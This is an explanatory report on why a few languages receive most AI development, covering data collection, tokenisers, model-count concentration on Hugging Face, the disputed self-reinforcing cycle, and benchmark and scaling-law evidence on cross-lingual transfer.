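# Why a few languages get most AI development: investment, data, digital infrastructure and the evidence for self-reinforcing concentration

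## How a language comes to be served by AI

Language AI is software that reads, writes, translates or speaks a human language. Most of it now runs on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text and produce new text a small piece at a time. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but developers have made most models, training texts and tests for a small number of them, with English far ahead. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 languages have enough digital text to have much effect on a modern model.

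Researchers disagree about why a few languages get most AI development, and their disagreement is easier to follow if you know the stages of that development. Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, is a good example. English is an official language in Malawi, but fewer than 4% of people speak it, so a chatbot that works well only in English is useful to very few people there. Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good lab started with Chichewa text scattered across the web, built a working chatbot, and documented each step.

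### From speech to a chatbot

A model needs digital text, and many languages have hardly any because their speakers talk far more than they write. Work on these languages has to start with recording speech. *Oral to Web* (2026) recorded about 107 hours of speech in 42 language varieties in Bangladesh and transcribed it in phonetic notation, producing 85,792 text entries. Chichewa already had pages on the web, so work on it could begin with collecting them.

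Most collectors start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The Chichewa pages came from *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a dataset built from 96 snapshots of that archive. The team set aside the English documents, about 40% of the total, and sorted the rest with a language detector. The detector compares short runs of letters with those typical of each language, then returns a best guess and a confidence score. If it has no label for a language, pages in that language are lost or labelled as another language.

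Language detection works worst for a small language with a large relative. Suppose the web holds a million Persian pages and a hundred pages in Gilaki, a related language of Iran, and the detector mistakes one Persian page in a thousand for Gilaki. The pages labelled Gilaki would then include a thousand in Persian and at most a hundred in Gilaki. In practice, when native speakers checked a sample of 2,000 pages for Penedo and colleagues, only 2.1% of the pages labelled Gilaki were in Gilaki. Keeping just the pages with distinctively Gilaki words or web addresses raised the share to only 27%.

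After detection, deduplication removes near-copies, and filtering removes pages that look like junk, such as those with too much repetition or none of the language's most common words. The finished dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have 10,000 documents or more, and 70% get over half their documents from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

A program called a tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. Tokenisers get their tokens from sample text, so one built mostly from English text tends to split other languages into small fragments. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a paper on a model for the Ugandan language Luganda, gives a ten-word sentence that takes 16 tokens with a tokeniser made for Luganda, 31 with the one in Google's Gemma and 34 with the one in Meta's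 Llama 3. This is only one sentence, and the makers of the Luganda tokeniser chose it. But a model works token by token, so a sentence split into twice as many tokens is slower and more expensive to process.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Recent large models have needed trillions of tokens. There isn't that much Chichewa text, so Zamir and colleagues started from Gemma 3, which could already process some Chichewa, and continued its pretraining on about 433 million tokens. A third was real Chichewa, a third was English, and a third was English that software had translated into Chichewa. In the version with 4 billion weights, the average score on Chichewa tests rose from 40.0 to 51.8. Training on raw Chichewa web text alone raised it to 48.8, about three quarters of the gain, without any cleaning,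 translating or mixing.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning fixes that, with thousands of examples that pair a request with a good reply. Small languages rarely have such examples, so developers manufacture them. For Luxembourgish, the makers of *LuxIT* (2025) had an existing model generate 227,507 pairs from Luxembourgish text. The Chichewa team mostly translated pairs from other languages. Large developers usually add a round of training on feedback, in which people or another model rank competing replies and the weights shift towards the preferred kind. The Chichewa project had no such round of its own. Instead it blended its model with Google's finished chat version of Gemma, by simple arithmetic on the weights:

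merged = base + 0.4 × (Google's chat model − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa model − base)

The blend mattered, because the unblended Chichewa model had become worse in many other languages.

Testing was harder than it would be for French, because the team found Chichewa in only two existing multilingual tests, one for translation and one for reading comprehension. They paid professionals to translate a set of exam questions and ran ten more tests through translation software. Their 4-billion-weight chatbot averaged 50.9 across all the tests, slightly above the 49.9 of a Gemma model about seven times its size, but it lost by nine points on the professionally translated exam questions. The chatbot had trained partly on machine-translated Chichewa, which may have made the machine-translated tests easier for it and inflated its average. The 12-billion-weight version beat the Gemma model on both measures.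 Microsoft then released the models, code and tests for anyone to use.

Some languages have too little text even for this. For Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, the same team built a translation system to turn questions into English before passing them to a chatbot. This recovered part of the accuracy lost when the chatbot was given questions in Inuktitut, though any mistranslation carries through to the answer.

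### One language or hundreds

A monolingual model is trained on one language, so developers can fit the tokeniser and filters to that language if they have enough text. Training a multilingual model spreads the cost over many languages and can benefit from cross-lingual transfer, where training on one language improves performance in another. The Chichewa chatbot falls between the two because it is a multilingual model with additional training in one language.

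When languages share a model of fixed size, adding more languages helps at first but makes results worse past some point. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The experiments in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) suggest that the main causes are small models and poor data rather than the number of languages. The effect also varies by language. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), multilingual models generally did worse than monolingual models of the same size on tests of single sentences, but Northern Sámi, which had the least data in the study, was among the languages that gained most consistently from sharing a model.

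The multilingual route also explains how a developer can announce support for hundreds of languages at once. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, distinguish three meanings of "support": the languages a model lists when a user asks, the languages in which it produces text that a detector recognises, and the languages in which it reliably does useful work. They asked five leading models of early 2026 to list their languages, using 20 different wordings. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. After a check with a language detector, 134 languages remained on at least one of its lists, and only English remained on all 20.

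A chatbot's description of itself is a poor guide to which languages it supports, but no major provider publishes a complete list to check it against. Across 203 languages, the models attempted an answer at least 94% of the time on most tasks and were right much less often. Users of a badly served language therefore get a confident wrong answer more often than a refusal.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model works in the languages it is said to cover. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) found 210 of 8,168 languages in nine well-known multilingual tests, while the stated coverage of one open model, Apertus, is 1,849 languages. Figures from Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, have the same problem because they count the models with declared support for a language. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini,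 Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such a count shows that someone directed effort at the language, but not whether the result works.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text, speech and software that developers can use to build AI, and a low-resource language has little. There is no agreed boundary between the two. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found "low-resource" or a similar label applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. The boundary is unclear partly because researchers mean different things by "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) identifies definitions based on money and history, the people and digital resources available, artefacts such as data and linguistic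 descriptions, and how much say speakers have in the technology.

Arabic shows how much the use of the label "low-resource" varies. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted languages into six classes by how much raw text they had and how much text people had annotated for training. It put Arabic in the top class, "The Winners", with six other languages. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) put Arabic in its middle group. Researchers who work on Arabic dialects call them low-resource, often with good reason. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) cites Arabic as a formerly low-resourced language to argue that a language can leave that condition.

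The six classes are still common shorthand. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reproduces a count of 2,191 languages in the bottom class, "The Left-Behinds". But the scheme predates today's large language models, and newer schemes classify languages by measured quantities of web text. Zamir and colleagues call a language extreme-low-resource up to 5 million words, low-resource up to 2 billion, mid-resource up to 100 billion and high-resource above that. On this scale, Chichewa is low-resource and Inuktitut is extreme-low-resource. The number of speakers only loosely predicts a language's tier. Icelandic has few speakers but a lot of web text, while Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, has millions of speakers but little web text.

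### Two measures of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few languages hold most of a total, such as models or data. One way to describe it is to rank languages from most to fewest models and see how fast the count falls. In a power law, the count at rank k is

x(k) = C / k^α

where C is the count at rank 1 and the exponent α sets the steepness. Zipf's law, which linguists know from the frequencies of words, is the case where α is about 1. If the top language has 10,000 models, the formula gives:

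| Rank | α = 0.9 | α = 1 (Zipf) | α = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,259 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 158 | 100 | 4 |

Each tenfold step down the ranking divides the count by about 8 when α is 0.9 and by about 50 when it is 1.7. These values are close to what Occhini and colleagues measured on Hugging Face for better-served and worse-served languages. A power law plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line with slope −α, and researchers usually estimate α by fitting such a line.

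The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in one number, from 0 when every language has the same amount to nearly 1 when one language has everything. If five languages have 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 models, 100 in all, the differences between every pair (80 − 10, 80 − 5 and so on through all ten pairs) add up to 326. Dividing that by the number of languages times the total number of models, 5 × 100, gives a coefficient of about 0.65. If each language had 20 models, every difference would be 0, and so would the coefficient. If one language had all 100, the coefficient would be 0.8, the maximum for five languages. With thousands of languages, the maximum is almost exactly 1.

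The Gini coefficient depends heavily on which languages are included. Adding five languages with no models to the example raises it from 0.65 to 0.83, although no language has gained or lost a model. Two studies can therefore report different coefficients for the same platform because one left out languages with no models.

### The supposed loop

Some researchers describe the stages above as a cycle with four links. First, digital infrastructure produces data, because people with internet access, and with keyboards and fonts for their script, put text online. Ta and Turner Lee (2023), in *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, describe how speakers with little access to digital services leave a small digital footprint, which gives developers little to collect. Second, more text makes better models. Third, better models lead to more use; Misra and colleagues argue that poor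 performance in a language makes AI less useful to its speakers and slows adoption. Fourth, use brings revenue, which attracts investment, which pays for more infrastructure and data. Occhini and colleagues see such a "self-reinforcing cycle" in their model counts, but its existence is disputed. Some expect other languages to catch up because models share learning across languages, and others think that income, state support and prestige would produce much the same ranking without a cycle. The cycle also depends on every link. For instance, if use of AI in a language brings its developers no extra investment, an early lead may last for years without growing in this way.

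## The case that concentration reinforces itself

Testing whether English's lead reinforces itself requires data over time, because a single count of models can only show that English is ahead. Occhini and colleagues at the University of Cambridge therefore tracked model counts on Hugging Face over five years. Their study makes the fullest case for self-reinforcement. Others who hold this view mostly add mechanisms that model counts can't measure, such as how speakers respond when a chatbot answers them badly.

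### Five years of model counts

The team started from 6,003 languages, living and extinct, that have a known location and at least one documented word. Hugging Face has a page listing how many models and datasets declare support for each language. The team reconstructed how these counts had changed using copies of the page that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, saved each December from 2020 to 2024. They included speech software so as not to leave out languages that people rarely write. They chose Hugging Face over research papers because much language software comes from outside universities and papers often don't specify which language they are about.

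When the team ranked languages by number of models, two power laws fitted the counts better than one. The exponent is 0.89 down to about rank 116 and 1.69 below that. On the fitted lines, the language at rank 100 has a little over half as many models as the one at rank 50, but the language at rank 400 has less than a third as many as the one at rank 200. English has about ten times as many models as the line predicts for the top language, while French, Spanish and Chinese are close to the line.

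The slope may change near rank 116 because several early multilingual datasets and models covered about that many languages. In Massoud and Ahmadi's inventory, the web dataset CC-100 covers 115 languages, and the models XLM-R, mT5 and XGLM cover 99, 107 and 113. Anyone who adapts such a model can copy its language labels, so a language on the list can gain models with little extra effort, while a language missing from it needs someone to start from scratch. If this explains the change in slope, it fits the argument that concentration reinforces itself, because choices that a few developers made between 2020 and 2022 still affect the counts.

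The growth figures matter more to the argument than the shape of the ranking. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year. Languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained 4.15 a year on average, or about one for every 12,000 in English. The same languages also stayed at the top of the ranking year after year. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening exponentially. They call the process "Zipfianisation" because the counts came to resemble a Zipf distribution within a few years.

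A single multilingual model can be labelled with a hundred languages. To check that this had not distorted the result, the team recounted using only models and datasets labelled with one language, and the concentration persisted. They also searched for language names in 7,417 papers about datasets and tests. The chance that a language has even one published test falls below half at rank 196, and the chance that it has several falls faster. These estimates are low because the search covered only one archive and ignored ambiguous names. Massoud and Ahmadi found a similar imbalance using a score that also counts grammars and dictionaries. Of 8,168 languages, 73.6% score below 10 out of 100, and fewer than 1% score above 75.

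### From fast growth to lock-in

Occhini and colleagues explain these figures in two stages, "hyper-growth followed by lock-in". In their account, developers decide which languages a model includes, often hundreds at once, based on commercial priorities and the text available on the web, whereas phones spread through the choices of individual buyers. When large language models took off, both criteria favoured languages that already had digital infrastructure, an advantage the team also connects with colonial history. Breakthroughs came first in dominant languages such as English. The number of speakers with at least one chatbot in their language then rose very fast, by the team's estimate faster at the outset than mobile phones or personal computers had spread.

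After that, the expansion slowed. Occhini and colleagues think this happened because developers turned to refining the strong models they already had, rather than because the job was nearly done and the remaining languages would soon catch up. If so, a language that missed the first stage would need developers to widen their coverage just when they had lost interest in doing so. As the strong models keep improving, developers have even less reason to start on a language where they have nothing to build on.

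The argument depends heavily on this second stage. The first stage describes only a head start, which can shrink if the leaders run into limits while the others keep growing. The head start lasts if developers respond to slower growth by concentrating on the leaders.

When a large company announces support for hundreds of languages, investors may assume that those languages no longer need other developers. Okolo and Tano (2024) write in *Closing the gap*, a Brookings Institution article, that investment in small, community-focused organisations has fallen for this reason. They think the investors are mistaken. Meta, for example, advertised high-quality translation among 200 languages, 55 of them African, but researchers found that its model lagged on everyday speech. Okolo and Tano argue that small local projects often do better because their developers know the language and its setting.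 If so, a large company's weak support for a language can drive out the developers most likely to serve it well. The article gives no figures for the fall in investment, so its size is unknown.

### Why effort stays with English

Occhini and colleagues call English "overresourced", meaning that it has so many models that another may add little, while most languages have few or none. They consider 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, ready for AI even though each has fewer than three models. One percent of a year's new English models would be 500, nearly one for each of these languages. Models for different languages don't cost the same, so this comparison gives a sense of scale, not an estimate of what a transfer of effort would achieve.

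Overresourcing would distinguish lock-in from a lead that still serves people well. If developers put their effort where it would help the most people, diminishing returns in English should by now be pushing some of that effort towards other languages. English keeps gaining models anyway, which suggests that something else attracts developers. Those who believe in the cycle think they are drawn by the lead itself, because it brings data, tools and customers.

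Nobody on the team measured what an additional English model is worth, though, and a count of models can't show this, because some are minor variations on existing models and others do something new. Even a redundant model can be profitable if it takes customers from a rival. Developers could therefore rationally keep producing English models long after English speakers had stopped gaining much from them.

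Developers also favour English when they adapt other people's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces which models on Hugging Face derive from which, and compares the languages listed for each original and its adaptation. If an original is listed as supporting English, French and Hindi and its adaptation only English, the method records one move from French to English and one from Hindi to English. Across the platform, adaptations have far fewer languages listed than their originals, and the moves are overwhelmingly towards English. The authors infer "considerable market pressure" for English products. They note that Hugging Face being an American company might explain part of the drift, but they found no comparable drift towards Chinese despite the growing number of Chinese models.

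If the language labels on adapted models are accurate, making the big models more multilingual will not be enough to spread development more evenly, because the people who adapt those models narrow the range of languages again. But the labels may exaggerate the narrowing, since a developer may list only English even though the model still works in other languages. The same study found that an adapted model's description is on average about half as long as the original's, and that about 30% of adapted models have descriptions with wording typical of automatic generation.

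Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in an article for the think tank CEPA that economic and geopolitical competition draws money and attention into a narrow set of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, which developers optimise for a few dominant languages. A company in such a race may gain more from a small improvement in English than from a large one in Burmese. Schlaepfer expects the gap between the dominant languages and the rest to keep growing and doubts that market forces will close it. The article gives no data for either forecast. It does point out that providers usually charge by the token, so people whose language splits into more tokens pay more for the same content. Some of them will presumably use AI less, which could reinforce the concentration.

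The economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler writes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) that closing the gap between languages will take deliberate investment. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries are underrepresented despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. This is a reason to expect neglect to continue, although a neglected language would not necessarily fall further behind.

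### How disadvantages multiply

Most of this evidence is about the languages with the most AI support. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) examines Bengali, which is poorly supported despite having roughly 285 million speakers, a literary history of more than 1,400 years and official status in Bangladesh. Roy and Roy chose it because its size rules out the easiest explanations for poor support. They describe much the same cycle as Occhini and colleagues, but their main contribution is to show how the disadvantages of a language outside that cycle combine.

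Roy and Roy identify four disadvantages for Bengali speakers. First, they are nearly 4% of the world's population, but Bengali makes up less than 0.5% of web content. Second, this leads to a shortage of training text. Roy and Roy compare 30 billion Bengali tokens in a large collection of Indian-language text with about 2 trillion English tokens in another collection, or about 67 English tokens for each Bengali one. They acknowledge that this ratio is only a rough guide because the collections come from different projects. Third, tokenisers split Bengali into smaller pieces than English. In their illustration, the programming error "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. Fourth, most AI tools run on remote servers, and only 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns and cities.

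Each of these disadvantages makes the others worse. If Bengali always needed 2.6 times as many tokens as English, as in the error message, 30 billion Bengali tokens would hold about as much content as 11.5 billion English ones. A developer would therefore need more Bengali tokens than English ones to teach a model the same things, but has far fewer. Poor internet connections also keep away many potential users, who might have given a company a reason to collect more data.

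Roy and Roy trace Bengali's disadvantage in AI to decisions that accumulated without anyone setting out to exclude the language. Engineers optimised tokenisers for the Latin script. Companies assumed that users would have a steady connection. Universities and journals gave more credit for new models than for new datasets, so few researchers had a reason to spend years collecting Bengali text. The effects persist because later developers build on earlier work. Someone who wants to make a Bengali programming tutor must first create training examples and tests, whereas someone making an English one can often start from what others have published.

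This explains well how a language with so many speakers can be badly served. It is weaker as evidence of a cycle, because the published figures Roy and Roy compile mostly describe Bengali at one point in time. They also report that research on Bengali has grown considerably over the past decade. Their figures are equally consistent with a widening gap and a large gap that is slowly closing.

### Speakers, researchers and the supply of text

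The cycle continues only if a poor model leads to less training text for the next one. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, propose that this happens when speakers switch languages. If a chatbot answers badly in Javanese, for example, its users switch to another language and write less Javanese online. The next model then has less Javanese to learn from, and its answers are also bad. Khanna and Li think the effect could spread beyond the internet, as young people conclude that they need a dominant language to make a living. Well-supported languages, by contrast, attract platforms, research grants and commercial products.

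Khanna and Li compared the strength of 7,613 languages among their speakers with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and little digital content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal. About 2,000 languages are above the median for strength and below it for online presence. Khanna and Li call these "Invisible Giants" and describe them as having millions of speakers, although a language can be above the median with far fewer. The comparison shows that having many speakers doesn't guarantee much text online, but it can't show that bad models reduce the amount of text. Khanna and Li acknowledge that without data over time they don't know whether the gaps are growing.

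A similar cycle can arise among researchers and funders, even without chatbot users. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) describes one for Kurdish, which has received little public investment compared with the dominant state languages of the countries where people speak it. Some of those who collected Kurdish data were unwilling or unable to release it under open licences, so others could not build on their work. The shortage of open data discourages investment, which in turn leaves little new data to share. A few decisions by institutions might break this cycle, since it does not depend on the habits of millions of speakers. The paper suggests coordinated open-source projects, sustained funding or a change of policy.

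Castillo Parra and Dawson make the most pessimistic version of the case in *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?* They argue that AI is becoming the main way people reach the internet, and that a community without AI in its language now could be "permanently invisible" to later systems. The other accounts rely on weaker claims. Occhini and colleagues expect the gap to keep widening without targeted intervention, which leaves open the possibility that intervention could narrow it.

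### Which premises are observed

The direct observations mostly show how large the gaps between languages are and how much the counts have grown. The causes connecting them are mostly inferred, including the claim that English grows faster because it is already ahead. English's large lead is self-reinforcing only if that claim is true.

| Premise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A few languages have most of the models, and English has about ten times as many as the fitted line predicts | Observed | Hugging Face counts; the imbalance also appears in published tests and in the scores of Massoud and Ahmadi |
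| English gains thousands of times more models a year than the languages at the bottom | Observed | December snapshots |
| Early investment went to languages with abundant data | Inferred | Model counts and web text, without records of spending |
| Developers now refine strong models instead of widening coverage | Inferred | The slowdown in the number of speakers newly covered |
| Another English model adds little | Inferred | The number of English models, without a measure of their benefit |
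| Adapted models declare fewer languages, and the changes favour English | Observed | Labels on Hugging Face; the market pressure behind them is inferred |
| Big companies' multilingual products draw money away from small developers | Asserted | Okolo and Tano, without figures |
| Disadvantages in text, tokenisers and internet access make one another worse | Partly observed | Figures for each in Bengali; their combined effect is inferred |
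| Poor models lead speakers to write less in their language online | Inferred | A comparison of languages at one time |
| English grows faster because it is already ahead | Inferred | The lead and the faster growth occur together |

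## The case that other languages catch up through shared training

The case for catching up is that the best models are multilingual and that training on one language improves others, so a lead in the number of models need not become a lasting lead in quality. A Yoruba speaker doesn't need a Yoruba model if one built mostly from other languages works well in Yoruba. Counts on Hugging Face can't show how often this happens, because they measure effort, not quality. English could keep gaining thousands of models for every one in Wolaytta while chatbots improved quickly in both. If this is right, the self-reinforcing cycle is weaker, because models would improve in a language with more text in other languages as well as more text in that language.

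### Scores over time

The longest record by language comes from *Multilingual support*, a page in the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The page gives scores on translations of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, as percentages of the same model's score in English. The table combines the versions of the page that were online in October 2025 and June 2026 with the one published in November 2026.

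| Claude model | Version of the page | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 (small) | October 2025 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | June 2026 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 (small) | November 2026 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 (medium) | October 2025 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (medium) | June 2026 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
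| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | November 2026 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Opus 4 (large) | October 2025 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Opus 4.1 (large) | June 2026 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Opus 5.5 (large) | November 2026 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5.2 (most capable) | November 2026 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Among the medium-sized models, the gap between Yoruba and English shrank from 35 points to about 6. Small models are cheaper to run but have larger gaps, which matters for people who can't pay for the best model. But even Haiku 5.5 does better in Yoruba, relative to English, than Opus 4.1 did. The order of the languages has barely changed, with Yoruba last in every row and Swahili next to last or tied with Bengali.

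Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test. The two earlier versions of the page used professional translations of MMLU into 14 languages. The November version uses Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages with translations of mixed quality. It excludes up to 1.7% of the questions because the model left them unanswered or a safety filter blocked them. The November models were also run at the highest reasoning effort setting. The fairest comparison is therefore between the first two versions, where Yoruba rose from 64.9 to 79.7 among the medium-sized models, a large gain that still left it well below parity.

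Scores relative to English also make the gap look smaller than it is when accuracy is high. If a model answered 95% of the English questions correctly, a relative score of 98.5 would mean 93.6% in Yoruba, or about 28% more mistakes. Small differences at this level are also mostly noise. In the June 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives an average of 93.2% across the 42 languages. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, it gives 93.6% for Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, and 94.0% for Fable 5.1.

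Other developers' models had much wider gaps as recently as 2025. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. The questions were harder than those in MMLU and had ten possible answers instead of four. The headline gap between languages with much and little data was 24.3 points, and some individual gaps were wider. Newer models have overtaken all 36, so the figure is out of date. The results are still useful because they include two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with and without a mode for reasoning at length before answering.

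| Qwen3 version | English | Telugu | Swahili | Swahili's gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 71.8 | 51.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 |
| 32 billion, reasoning | 74.9 | 70.3 | 56.7 | 18.2 |
| 235 billion weights | 73.5 | 66.7 | 56.3 | 17.2 |
| 235 billion, reasoning | 80.7 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 9.9 |

Switching on reasoning mode cut the smaller model's gap between Telugu and English from about 21 points to under 5 without giving it any extra Telugu text, as we would expect if general improvements also help languages with little data. The gap varies with the model and its settings, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for it. On the same questions in the same year, Swahili was 4.5 points behind English in DeepSeek-R1 and 36 points behind in Microsoft's Phi-4.

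Results from African-language tests are less encouraging, but older. *IrokoBench* (2024) used questions that people had translated into 16 African languages, and all 16 models it covered did much worse in these languages than in English. They did better in Swahili than in the others, probably because there is more Swahili text on the web. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) summarises AfroBench, a broader test with 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. Performance closely followed the amount of digital text in a language, and specialised models sometimes beat much larger general ones. Shikwambane works for Lelapa AI, which sells African-language software and so has an interest in the finding about specialised models. The summary gives no scores for individual models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for the models of late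 2026.

None of these scores shows why the gap narrowed. Anthropic doesn't publish how much Yoruba text its models train on, and may have added more, including machine translations. MMLU has also been public for years, so a model that memorised a question and its answer in English could recognise the question in Yoruba. That is a kind of sharing between languages, but it wouldn't help with new problems. Separating these causes takes experiments in which researchers control the training data.

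### How text in one language helps another

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 such experiments in *ATLAS*. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion weights on different mixtures of languages from MADLAD-400, a web dataset covering more than 400 languages. They then measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

They fitted the results with this formula:

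loss = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

N is the number of weights. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The new part is D_eff, the effective data for the language of interest:

D_eff = S(D_own) + τ₁ S(D₁) + τ₂ S(D₂) + τ₃ S(D₃) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_own is the number of training tokens in the language itself. D₁ to D₃ are the numbers of tokens in three other languages that often appear alongside it in the mixtures, and D_other is the number of all remaining tokens. Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the language itself.

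The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U different tokens and training uses no more than that, they count in full. Beyond that point, when the model is rereading the same text,

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast rereading loses its value. However often the model rereads the text, S never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). MADLAD-400 has 770 million tokens of Swahili. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, endless repetition could never make them worth more than about 2.3 billion.

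Training repeatedly on the same text therefore can't make up for a shortage of it, which leaves the other terms. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 7.9 billion of Hindi. Suppose an English token were worth only a hundredth of a Hindi token to a model learning Hindi (again an invented figure). The English text would still be worth 28 billion Hindi tokens, more than three times all the Hindi in the dataset. So the case for catching up holds even if transfer is weak, provided that it is positive and the model is big enough to absorb that much English.

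To check whether the extra terms were needed, Longpre and colleagues predicted results that they had kept out of the fit. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With only a language's own text in the formula, R² for the largest multilingual models was −0.75. Adding the text in other languages raised it to 0.89. For mixtures of languages not used in the fit, giving three of the other languages their own weights raised R² from 0.66 to 0.82. How well a model learns a language therefore depends on the other text it is trained on, and on which languages that text is in.

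To find out which languages help which, the team trained models with 2 billion weights on two languages at a time, half and half. They compared each with a model that had read 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, and recorded how many tokens in total the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed / 42 billion)

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion in the target language, the same number as the monolingual model. The second language has neither helped nor hurt, so the score is 0. The score is +0.5 if the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The published grid covers 1,444 combinations of 38 languages, but the team measured fewer than a hundred directly and estimated the rest from experiments that used less compute.

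Related languages helped each other, for example Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. A shared script mattered even more than a shared language family. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that don't averaged −0.39, probably because languages with the same script can share tokens. What a model learns about the token "nacional" from Spanish is also useful in Catalan and Portuguese, whereas Russian and Spanish have hardly any tokens in common.

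Both averages are below zero, which counts against the case. At this size, two languages picked at random usually interfered with each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language, but even a top-five partner can have a negative score. As model size increased, pairs that helped each other did so slightly more, and the scores of pairs that interfered moved towards zero. Longer training had little effect.

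Across all language pairs, how much training on language A helps language B barely predicts how much B helps A (the correlation is −0.11). English in particular helps other languages more than they help it, and it lost the most efficiency when the team moved from monolingual to multilingual training. This asymmetry helps other languages catch up, but it also gives a company interested only in English customers a technical reason to leave them out.

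### The price of adding languages

A model has a limited number of weights, and each language it learns uses some of them. This is the curse of multilinguality from the first section. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on between 4 and 50 languages in equal shares and fitting a second formula:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages and D is the number of tokens in each. The first fraction is the loss from having too few weights, and the second is the loss from having too little text. The fitted φ is 0.11, so adding languages slightly worsens the shortage of weights. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so adding languages slightly eases the shortage of text, because each language benefits from what the model learns in the others.

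This is probably compatible with the negative transfer scores, because a transfer score combines two effects at one fixed model size, while the formula separates them. Training on a second language can help a model with the first, but it also uses some of the model's capacity, so the overall effect can still be harmful.

The formula gives the price of adding languages without making the existing ones worse. If the number of languages is multiplied by r, both fractions stay at their old values when

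- the number of weights grows by r^(φ/α),
- the text per language changes by r^(ψ/β), and
- the total text grows by r^(1 + ψ/β).

With the fitted constants, φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β is about −0.27. The table applies these values to a made-up model that goes from 10 languages to 40.

| | 10 languages | 40 languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.4 times |
| Tokens in total | 100 billion | 274 billion | 2.74 times |
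| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 6.85 billion | 32% less |
| Training compute | 1 unit | 3.84 units | about 3.8 times |

Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so a forty-language model with 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the tokens of a ten-language model needs about 3.8 times the compute. Four separate ten-language models would need four times the compute, so sharing one model saves only about 4%. Adding small languages to a multilingual model therefore still takes substantial compute. Because the shared model is 40% larger, it also uses more compute for every answer, including answers in the original ten languages.

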